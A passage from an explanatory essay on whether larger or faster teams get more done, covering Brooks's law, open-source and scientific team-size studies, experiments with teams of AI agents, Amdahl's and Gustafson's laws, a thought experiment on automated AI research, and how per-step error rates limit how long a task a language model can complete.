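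Later experiments found that people slacked less when they knew someone was measuring their individual output. Poor coordination needs other remedies. In research, for example, two people might run the same experiment or write pieces of software that do not work together.

### Communication and newcomers

A group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs who might need to talk. Ten people make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so a tenfold increase in people brings a 110-fold increase in pairs. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) note in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* that this is an upper limit, because not every pair needs to communicate.

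Suppose every pair does, and that keeping up with one colleague takes 1% of a person's working time, or about 24 minutes a week.

| People | Possible links | Time each person spends communicating | Total output, in full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9% | 9.1 |
| 25 | 300 | 24% | 19 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 49% | 25.5 |
| 75 | 2,775 | 74% | 19.5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99% | 1 |

Output per person falls from the start, but total output keeps rising until the group has about 50 members. Beyond that, each new member takes up more of the others' time than he or she contributes.

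Training new members also slows a group down. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", a claim known as Brooks's law. Newcomers have to learn about the project before they can help, and the people who teach them have to stop their own work.

Suppose six programmers have ten weeks of work left, and their manager adds four recruits. Each recruit needs four weeks of training, which takes up half of one experienced programmer's time. During those four weeks, the team does the work of four people instead of six. All ten then work at full speed and finish after about 8.4 weeks, which saves more than a week. If only five weeks of work had remained, adding the recruits would have stretched it to 5.4 weeks. On these assumptions, recruits save time only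 if more than six weeks of work remain, even before counting the rise in possible links between pairs of team members from 15 to 45.

### What hierarchy and modular design cost

A company of a hundred people can avoid most of the 4,950 links by forming ten teams of ten, each with a leader who talks to the other leaders. This leaves 450 links within the teams and 45 between the leaders, for a total of 495, a tenth of the original number. If each link still takes 1% of a person's time, ordinary members spend 9% of their time communicating and leaders spend 18%.

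However, a message to a member of another team must now go through two leaders, which means it is told three times. If each telling preserves 90% of what matters, only 73% arrives. The leaders also have to recognise which details are worth passing on, and they may not think of the person who could use a detail.

Brooks favoured what he called a surgical team, in which a few highly skilled programmers write most of the code and everyone else supports them. This keeps the number of people designing the system very small, but it limits how much the project can gain from adding programmers.

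Modular design reduces how much programmers need to talk to each other by changing the product instead of the organisation. They agree on what each part of the software will do for the others, and each team then builds its part without knowing how the rest work inside. The computer scientist David Parnas argued for this in the early 1970s. Brooks at first disagreed because he thought every programmer should see all the code, but he later wrote that Parnas had been right.

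The saving lasts only while the division into parts remains a good one. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark reported in 1990 that established makers of equipment for printing computer chips repeatedly lost their lead when a new generation of machines changed how familiar components fitted together. Their engineers understood the components well, but the firms had organised their teams and communication around the old arrangement. Yudkowsky's objection to dividing up research applies here too.

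### Do open-source projects gain or lose from size?

Open-source software is well suited to measuring these effects because anyone can contribute and the record of every change is public. *How much is the Whole Really more than the Sum* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) examined 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. It compared the number of people active in each five-day period with the number of commits, or sets of changes, they submitted. Output had an elasticity of about 4/3 with respect to the number of active people, so twice as many programmers produced about 2.5 times as many commits.

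They proposed two explanations. One is that work triggers more work, as when one programmer's new feature lets another add something to it or prompts a third to fix a fault. The other is that a few people make most of the commits, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. Under the second explanation, returns would increase without anyone becoming more productive. But it explains only part of the effect in their main example, the Apache web server, where the spread of commits among contributors implies an elasticity of about 1.1 and they measured 1.5.

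In 2016 Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer reached the opposite conclusion after studying 58 large projects. They counted as a team member anyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days, and measured output by the number of characters changed each week. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, a reply by Maillart and Sornette (2016), reports that output per member had an elasticity of −0.86 with respect to team size. Doubling the team therefore raised total output by only about 10%.

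Both results could describe the same project. If five people make ten commits in a quiet week and ten people make 25 in a busy one, comparing the two weeks gives an elasticity of 1.32. But if 100 people have contributed over the past ten months, and another 100 join and make one commit each over the next ten, the team doubles while the average number of commits per week rises by only about 14%.

Neither comparison shows what would happen if a project recruited another programmer. An approaching release may increase both the number of people working in a week and the amount each person does. A popular project may also attract many casual contributors who never intended to do much.

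Both research groups thought their choice of projects explained much of the disagreement, since most projects in the first sample had fewer than 50 contributors and the second sample included only larger projects. Gut and Goldman (2024) tested this in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* by applying each method to both samples. The table shows how many projects had increasing returns.

| Method | Projects from the 2014 study | Projects from the 2016 study |
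|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues' | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| The same, keeping all estimates | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes and colleagues' | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| The same, leaving out the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The method mattered much more than the choice of projects. Gut and Goldman also found a bias in each method. Sornette and colleagues had apparently kept only estimates that differed from zero with high statistical confidence, which removed many of the low ones. The method of Scholtes and colleagues was sensitive to a project's first months, when a small team may upload code it wrote long before and so look extremely productive. With both biases corrected and all the projects included, one method still shows increasing returns in 85% of cases and the other in 37%.

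Because small projects vastly outnumber large ones, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, chose similar numbers of projects from each of ten ranges of team size. Among the active projects they considered, 95,763 had two to four members and only 28 had more than 871. In their final sample of 201 projects, productivity per person fell strongly as teams grew. Gut and Goldman report that the same study found slightly increasing returns in teams of fewer than 20 and diminishing returns in larger ones. Sornette and colleagues' own elasticities also fell to about 1 or below once more than 30 to 50 people were active.

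Growth therefore most likely brings a modest gain in small teams and a loss in large ones. Gote and colleagues attribute the loss to changes in how people collaborate, and productivity was lower where programmers more often had to edit other people's code. But the exact figures are not very reliable. *Oops!... I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated three studies of software teams with four different data-extraction programs, and the choice of program changed the conclusion of one study. The number of commits or characters is also a poor measure of whether the software became more useful.

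### Large and small teams in science

Size may also change the kind of work a group does. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017, published in *Nature* in 2019), Wu, Wang and Evans compared tens of millions of papers, patents and software projects. They found that small teams tended to introduce new ideas and problems, while large teams tended to develop existing ones.

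Their evidence comes from the disruption index, the measure that Chu and Evans applied to large scientific fields. For any paper, it equals

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only its references. D is 1 if the paper completely replaces the work it drew on, and −1 if everyone who cites it also cites that earlier work.

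The dispute is over what happens when a paper has many references. Suppose each later paper that cites it has a 2% chance of also citing any given one of its references. If it has 20 references, about 33% of those later papers will cite at least one of them. If it has 50, about 64% will. If we ignore R, the index falls from 0.34 to −0.27, even though the paper's ideas are no less original.

*Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) reports that small teams were still more disruptive after controlling for period and the numbers of references and citations. It also finds that counting citations for only five years can make large teams look more disruptive, because small teams' most original work may take a decade or more to be recognised.

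*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) disputes this using about 60 million publications. Large teams cite more references, and when the number of references is held equal across team sizes, larger teams are more disruptive than small ones. The study also introduces a measure that compares a paper with each of its references separately. By this measure, disruption rose with team size in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. The new measure also identified recognised breakthroughs, such as Nobel Prize work, better than the original measure did.

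In their reply, *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) argue that the new measure misclassifies improvements on existing ideas as disruptive work and is itself sensitive to the number of references. They find no such systematic bias in the original index. The two sides disagree about a statistical property of that index, so independent researchers should be able to settle at least that part of the argument.

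Even a settled answer would not show which team size makes the best use of scientists, because both measures rate individual papers rather than what each scientist produces. If a paper by ten people is twice as likely to be disruptive as a paper by one, but each of the ten could have written a paper alone in the same time, they would produce five times as many disruptive papers on average by working separately. Some projects, such as building a particle detector, are also impossible for one person.

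### Assigning people to teams

All of these studies compare teams whose size the researchers did not set, so larger teams may do worse for reasons other than their size. *The Influence of Individual and Team Cognitive Ability*, a field study of nuclear power plants, found that larger crews of operators did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the crews' mental ability. They suggest that managers may add people to crews that are already struggling.

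An experimenter can avoid this problem by setting each team's size. Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) did so in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, with 47 teams of 1 to 32 people. The teams did "crisis mapping", turning reports about a disaster into a map for relief workers.

In a crisis-mapping task, people in teams put in less effort than people working alone, as in Ringelmann's experiments, partly because they chose easier and less productive parts of the job. But they also collaborated more as teams grew, and the largest teams did better than the same number of people working independently. The gains from collaboration outweighed the lost effort, at least up to 32 people. The task suits groups because members can process different reports at the same time and correct each other's entries on a shared map. A task with fewer separate parts might give the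 opposite result.

### Teams of AI agents

Experiments are much easier with AI agents, because a researcher can give exactly the same agent the same task alone and in a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent agents whose answers the system simply joined together
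- agents working under a coordinator
- agents that debated with one another as equals
- a hybrid with both a coordinator and direct discussion

Most teams had three working agents. All agents had the same tools and instructions, and each team had roughly the same total computing budget as the single agent. The experiment therefore tested whether dividing a fixed amount of computing among several agents helps, not what happens when a developer pays for more.

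| Task | Single agent's score | Best team, relative to the single agent | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

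Across all the tasks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero. The financial questions divided naturally, so one agent could study company filings, another the news and a third the firm's operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients into place and made the object. The teams assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and then used much of their budget on discussion.

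Kim and colleagues estimate that doubling the number of agents in a team roughly triples the number of turns they take. With a fixed budget, this leaves each agent little room to think once a team has more than three or four members. In separate tests of up to nine agents, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped benefiting from added agents at a smaller team size.

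Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of a set of tasks. This rule correctly predicted about 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in software repair and computer administration. But the statistical support is weaker than they suggest. With only six sets of tasks, the threshold effect is no longer significant once the analysis allows for similarities within each set. The main finding that remains significant is that tasks easier for one agent are also easier for a team.

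When the web task was repeated with three later models from the end of 2025, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, single agents scored 45%, 36% and 34%, and the best teams scored 48%, 50% and 48%. For the two Gemini models, that was a relative gain of about 40%, far more than the earlier models' average. The study's formula for choosing a team predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three models, but the hybrid was not the best for any of them. Results from one set of tasks don't establish whether the losses in Minecraft would also have shrunk with these models.

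Wu, Liang and Hu tested larger teams, of up to 32 agents, on building web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in teams of about eight, while the total kept rising with team size. They describe eight as the most efficient size, but they base this on token use and not on the quality of the applications. An agent may use fewer tokens because it has less to do. They also designed a team with a coordinator and restricted communication. It matched other designs in quality and used about as many tokens, but took longer to finish.

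### Copies that make the same mistakes

Copies of one AI model avoid some of the costs of human teams. A developer can copy an agent in the middle of a job, along with the notes and conversation it is working from, so the delay Brooks described from training new team members almost disappears. Copies also have no obvious reason to work less hard when others are working, although some of Kirgis and colleagues' agents stopped with money left.

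Copies also lose efficiency to communication. As soon as two copies start different work, each learns things that the other does not know, which it must then summarise in messages.

Using copies creates a new problem because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that several advisers each answer 80% of questions correctly, and the group adopts the majority's answer. If their errors are independent, three advisers are right 90% of the time and a hundred are almost always right. Now suppose they share a misconception that makes all of them wrong on 10% of the questions, and that their other errors are independent. Three are then right 87% of the time, and adding more advisers cannot raise accuracy above 90%. Agreement among the copies is also most misleading on the questions affected by the shared misconception, because none of them objects.

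There is little direct evidence on how much this matters in agent teams. Kim and colleagues found that runs with the most overlap between agents' work succeeded slightly less often, but the correlation was very weak. On the web task, they also compared teams of mixed models with teams of only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated as equals scored two percentage points higher on average, while mixed teams with a coordinator scored about 13 points lower. Nearly all of these mixtures combined a stronger and a weaker model from the same company, and such models may well share training data and errors. The experiment therefore mostly shows the effect of adding a weaker model, and provides little evidence on the value of adding one that makes different mistakes.

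## Is faster thinking worth more than more thinkers?

The same computer chips can run a few AI researchers quickly or many slowly. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) imagine an AI system as good at research as the best humans. They suppose that about ten H100 AI chips could run either one copy at 50 times human speed or 50 copies at human speed.

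A single fast copy of a model and 50 slower copies produce the same amount of thinking per day. Greenblatt and Lifland leave out the savings from running a model slowly, which would favour the 50 copies. Whether the fast copy gets more done depends largely on how much of the work has to happen in order.

### Amdahl's law

Serial steps must wait for earlier steps to finish, while parallel steps can happen at the same time. Builders cannot put the roof on before the walls are up, but several can lay bricks at once.

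Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, argued that serial steps limit how much extra processors can speed up a computer. Amdahl (1967) estimated that 40% of the instructions computers carried out were "housekeeping", such as managing data, and that this work seemed to be serial. Designers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. He therefore put the limit at five to seven times the speed of a single processor.

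Amdahl's paper has no equations, but later writers turned his argument into a formula. If a fraction *s* of the work is serial and N workers share the rest equally, they finish

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

times as fast as one worker.

Suppose a project would take one person 100 days, and 90% of the work can be divided among workers. A hundred workers would still need 10 days for the part that can't be divided, but they would finish the rest in 0.9 days. The project would take them 10.9 days, making them about 9.2 times as fast as one person. Adding more workers could never raise the speed-up above 10, because the indivisible part would still take 10 days.

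| Serial share of the work | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | Unlimited workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times as fast | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

When 10% of the work is serial, adding workers can raise speed only up to a limit, and the elasticity of speed with respect to workers falls from an average of 0.24 between 10 and 100 workers to 0.03 between 100 and 1,000. Jones's equation for technological progress holds the corresponding elasticity, the duplication parameter λ, constant, so adding researchers can raise the rate of discovery without limit.

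Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers it implausible that adding researchers could speed up progress without limit. In his example of a factory that makes robots, no number of today's engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Better tools can raise the limit. An accurate simulator of the production line, for instance, would let engineers test many changes at once.

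### A larger job in the same time

In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) reported results from a computer with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. His team simulated stress in a beam, waves and fluid flow, and 0.4–0.8% of the work was serial. Amdahl's formula limits the speed-up for such work to about 110 to 200, but Gustafson reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021.

Gustafson got these figures by making the simulations larger as he added processors. Scientists with a more powerful computer usually use a finer grid or simulate more time steps rather than run the same calculation faster. He found that enlarging the simulations mostly added parallel work, while serial tasks such as loading the program took about as long as before.

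Now give the hundred workers the full 100 days. They spend ten days on the serial part and 90 on the parallel part, in which they do 9,000 person-days of work. One person would need 9,010 days for the same job, so it is about 90 times as large as the original. In general, if *s* is the share of the available time that serial work takes up, N workers can finish a job

s + (1 − s)N

times as large as one worker can in that time.

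Amdahl's law gives the time saved on a fixed job, and Gustafson's gives the increase in project scope when the time is fixed. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) argues that the two laws are identical and that the dispute arose from misunderstandings. The example is consistent with this. Serial work makes up ten of the larger job's 9,010 days, or 0.11%, and Amdahl's formula with that share also gives a speed-up of 90.

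Gustafson's result depends on the serial part staying the same size. The next table shows what a hundred workers could finish in 100 days if the serial part grew with the job.

| How the serial part grows | Size of the job, relative to the original |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 90 times |
| With the square root of the job's size | 39 times |
| In proportion to the job's size | 9.2 times |

Surveying 90 towns instead of one may need little extra serial work, because every team can use the same questionnaire. A spacecraft with 90 times as many parts probably needs more rounds of design and testing, each of which has to wait for the previous one.

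### What speed can shorten

Faster thinking shortens both serial and parallel thinking, but not waiting time. A chemical reaction takes just as long when the chemist thinks faster. Suppose a project takes one person 100 days, with 30 spent on serial thinking, 50 on parallel thinking and 20 on waiting for results.

| Who does the work | Serial thinking | Parallel thinking | Waiting | Total | Speed-up |
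|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 30 days | 50 days | 20 days | 100 days | 1 |
| Ten people | 30 | 5 | 20 | 55 | 1.8 |
| One person thinking ten times as fast | 3 | 5 | 20 | 28 | 3.6 |
| Ten people thinking ten times as fast | 3 | 0.5 | 20 | 23.5 | 4.3 |
| Unlimited people or unlimited speed of thought, whichever is better | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 5 |

Speed helps more here because it shortens the 30 days of serial thinking, which ten people cannot do. The fast thinker also does not have to keep colleagues informed or risk repeating their work. But waiting now takes up 71% of the project, so another tenfold increase in speed would save only about seven more days.

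Jones's equation gives a similar result. If every researcher thinks ten times as fast and never has to wait, they do ten years of research in one year, so discoveries come ten times as fast whatever the value of λ. With ten times as many researchers instead, discoveries come only about three times as fast if λ is 0.48, the estimate for patents within US firms.

More thinkers have an advantage over faster ones when they think differently from each other. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Fifty copies of the same AI model offer little of this variety, so the case for speed is stronger when the alternative is adding copies rather than people.

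### Problems that resist division

Some jobs look serial until someone finds a way to divide the work. One person adding up a million numbers has to do 999,999 additions in a row. Half a million people could finish in 20 rounds by each adding two numbers, then pairing up to add their results, and so on.

Computer scientists have tried to identify the problems for which no such shortcut exists. P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NC is the class of problems, such as addition, that many processors can solve much faster, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of the size. The number of processors must also stay within a fixed power of the size.

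The best candidates for problems that are in P but not in NC are the "P-complete" problems. One example is working out the output of a network of logic gates, where each gate has to wait for the gates that feed it. Any problem in P can be translated fairly easily into any P-complete problem, so a highly parallel method for one P-complete problem would give a highly parallel method for every problem in P.

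*Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) reports that researchers had failed to find such a method. Most experts doubt that one exists, according to *What Every Computer Scientist Needs To Know About Parallelization* (2025). Nobody has proved that none exists, so the existence of inherently serial problems remains a conjecture.

Even if the conjecture is true, it rules out only the very large speedups that define NC. A P-complete problem that takes one processor a million steps might take many processors a thousand steps.

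*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that many problems that matter for AI are inherently serial, including predicting how many colliding objects will move and answering mathematical questions. The paper compares easy and hard Sudoku puzzles. In an easy one, a player can fill in many blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on others. A hundred people could solve a hundred easy puzzles at once, but they would be much less help with a single hard one.

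Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument concerns the hardest cases. A parallel method may solve most cases that come up in practice, or give a good enough approximation.

Their argument also applies to how AI models think. Most language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so the number of serial steps per token is fixed. A model that writes out its reasoning gets more serial steps, because each new token can build on earlier ones. This may be why GPT-3 did better at nested arithmetic when it worked out one bracket at a time. Many short attempts at an inherently serial problem are a poor substitute for one long chain of reasoning.

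### When each result decides the next question

Researchers often need one result before they can choose the next experiment, though no theorem shows that research is inherently serial. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas described this in an interview quoted in the forum discussion of *Slow corporations*. His colleagues think of a change to a model, test it at several sizes and try to understand what went wrong. A change that helps a small model can harm a larger one, and the team then has to work out why before it knows what to test next.

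Douglas said that many people already have long lists of ideas and that the hard part is deciding which to pursue on incomplete evidence. Extra researchers who only add to those lists would therefore help less than researchers who interpret results faster or better.

A laboratory could try to avoid the wait by running every possible follow-up at once. If a line of research takes ten experiments in a row, and each has two possible results that lead to different next experiments, running all the branches together takes 1,023 experiments instead of ten. With five possible results at each step, it takes about 2.4 million. Parallel work can replace serial work, but the number of experiments rises very quickly with the length of the chain. The laboratory would also have to foresee every possible result.

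### The slow-corporation thought experiment

Greenblatt and Lifland use three imaginary companies to ask how much faster AI research would go if AI systems did all of it. NormalCorp is like a leading AI company of the near future. SlowCorp has fewer and slower researchers, and AutomatedCorp has more and faster ones.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
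| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to leading companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which its researchers think and work 50 times as fast as people. A factor of three in that speedup comes from working day and night. All three companies have the same total computing power, equal to 10 million H100s running for a year, so AutomatedCorp has fewer chips for each year its researchers experience.

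Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. They argue that going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should speed up progress by at least as much as going from NormalCorp to SlowCorp slows it, which would make AutomatedCorp at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is 20 times.

The comparison rests on several assumptions:

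- The AI researchers match the best humans, and a lack of variety among copies does not hold them back.
- Earlier progress has made it cheap to run these researchers and to experiment on fairly capable models.
- Only total computing power matters, so no company gains or loses from having more or less time in which to run a computation.
- Extra staff bring sharply diminishing returns. Greenblatt and Lifland in effect use a λ of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 researchers and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, so each increase roughly triples the value of the workforce.

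One reply in the forum discussion is that SlowCorp is at an unfair disadvantage. AI companies have developed methods that suit their present mix of researchers and chips, and an ordinary training run takes longer than SlowCorp's week. A company that had always worked under SlowCorp's conditions would have found ways to train models in a day. Part of SlowCorp's handicap therefore comes from the sudden change, and the opposite change would not give AutomatedCorp a matching advantage.

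Greenblatt and Lifland themselves raise the objection that losing an input can hurt more than gaining it helps. For example, cutting a farmer's water to a hundredth of the usual amount would greatly reduce the wheat harvest, but supplying a hundred times as much would hardly increase it. They doubt that AI research is like this, because its computing power grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 and remained useful. A commenter replied that the scarce input may be experiments close in scale to the largest models, and that the number of these had not grown in the same way.

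Another participant in the discussion pointed out that faster researchers mainly get more time to think between experiments, and tentatively expected steeply diminishing returns from that extra time.

Greenblatt and Lifland defend the symmetry by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. If the aliens used the same thought experiment to conclude that thinking at human speed would hardly help them, they would be wrong. Without evidence that human speed is special, people should not assume that further increases would help much less.

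The share of time spent waiting would be such evidence. Suppose 20% of NormalCorp's year consists of waiting that faster thinking cannot shorten. Its work would take 40 times as long if its researchers thought 50 times more slowly, but would go only 4.6 times faster if they thought 50 times faster. The aliens could tell that their position was different because they would spend only 0.5% of their time waiting.

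By the same reasoning, AutomatedCorp can be 20 times as fast as NormalCorp only if unavoidable waiting takes up less than 5% of NormalCorp's year. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that only total computing power matters, which removes much of this waiting from the comparison.

It is uncertain how much waiting is unavoidable. Better researchers might need fewer experiments to learn the same thing. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts training runs that take months among the main obstacles to accelerating progress, but argues that more efficient algorithms could make the runs progressively shorter.

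Greenblatt and Lifland accept that experiments could give better evidence than intuition. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Running the same agents at different speeds would extend his test to measure the value of faster thinking.

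## What decides how long a project a system can finish?

Project scope depends on how often a system makes mistakes and whether it can correct them, because a longer project has more chances for mistakes. More researchers and faster thinking can shorten a project, but neither helps if a mistake ruins it.

If a system can't correct any mistakes, the formula of Sinha and colleagues gives the longest project it can finish. With accuracy *p* per step, the chance of completing H steps is *p* to the power H, and setting this equal to the required success rate *s* gives

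H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% success rate | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

When errors are rare, the number of steps H that a system can attempt with a 50% chance of success is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step. Requiring a 99% chance of success reduces H to about one-seventieth of that.

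### The O-ring theory

In the same year as his study of population, Kremer used a similar multiplication to explain differences in wages and wealth. He named his O-ring theory after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Each task in making a product has a quality between 0 and 1, and the product's value is proportional to these qualities multiplied together. A product that requires ten tasks, each done at 95% quality, has 60% of its maximum value. At 99% quality it has 90%, so workers who are 4% better produce about 50% more.

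A firm in this theory can't replace one careful worker with two careless ones. Total output is also higher when the best workers work together. Suppose two firms each need two workers, and the four available have qualities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. If each firm hires one good and one poor worker, their combined output is 0.90 (0.45 from each). If one firm hires both good workers and the other hires both poor ones, their combined output is 1.06 (0.81 and 0.25). Kremer argued that this could help explain why pay differs so much between countries, and why rich countries make more complicated products.

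Sinha and colleagues' formula describes an extreme case of the O-ring theory, in which every task has the same chance of success and a product with one fault is worth nothing.

### A test of adding up

Sinha and colleagues tested language models on a task that needs almost no planning or knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "alarm" stands for 88 and "coach" for −31, the total after both words is 57.

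Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families first answered without reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give about a 50% chance, so the model must have become less accurate after its near-perfect start.

The models were also nearly perfect at looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers when that was all they had to do. They had more trouble doing both while keeping track of a total.

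To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers, making some of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models made more new mistakes when their history contained more old ones. An answer counted as right if it correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the new mistakes were not just old errors carried forward. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) stayed almost perfect for 100 turns when their history was correct, but became less accurate when it contained errors.

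One possible explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it began, so they are likely to follow a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues also read records of failures in three more realistic tests of AI agents and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled this pattern.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers without it. Among the models that reasoned, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with a success rate of at least 80%, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 2,000, a difference of 0.04 percentage points per step that made GPT-5's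 longest sum five times as long as Claude 4 Sonnet's.

Those models date from 2025, and newer ones can do much more without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete about half of tasks that take a person 15–40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the tasks in the test. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass seven minutes on this measure by 2028.

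### Are these increasing returns?

Project length rises steeply with accuracy, but it may not do so with cognitive capacity, because a small gain in accuracy could require a large increase in capacity.

Suppose the error rate is proportional to capacity^(−a). Project length is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate, so it grows roughly as capacity^a, where *a* is the elasticity of length with respect to capacity. Returns increase only if *a* is above 1. A project ten times as long requires a hundred times the capacity if *a* is 0.5, ten times if *a* is 1, and about 4.6 times if *a* is 1.5.

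Sinha and colleagues give no value for *a* because they had at most four model sizes from any one family, which they considered too few to fit a curve. But they found that larger models lasted for many more turns, and wrote that the improvements "do not seem diminishing".

However, the gains can look undiminished even when *a* is below 1, because each doubling of a model's size can still add more turns than the last. If length grows with the square root of size, three doublings might raise it from 4 turns to 5.7, 8 and then 11.3, so length less than triples while size grows eightfold. The Qwen3 models also spanned an eightfold range, from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the largest lasted fewer than 15 turns. For returns to have increased over that range, the smallest would have had to last fewer than two.

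### What checking changes

The formula assumes no one corrects mistakes. Suppose a programmer makes an error in 1% of steps, but tests catch nine out of ten errors in time to fix them. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an error in the program, so the longest project the programmer has a 50% chance of finishing grows from 69 steps to 693. If tests caught every error, errors would no longer limit project length, though repairs would still take time.

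Models are not always good at checking their own work. When Sinha and colleagues told models to check the previous total at every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of context. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

A system can instead compare several independent answers at every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models at the time could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes 31 or 63 moves, but failed with more.

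The MAKER system used a separate call to a language model for each move. The model received a general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. Because the prompt omitted the rest of the history, old mistakes could not lead to new ones in the way Sinha and colleagues had found.

MAKER asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability *p* and all the wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right move with probability

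1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The table shows the resulting chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves.

| Required lead (k) | Each answer right 99% of the time | Right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 2 | Almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | Almost 100% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three and used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, which completed the puzzle without error. More expensive reasoning models would have added thousands of dollars to the cost.

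Voting works only if the answers do not share mistakes. MAKER therefore discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, both signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

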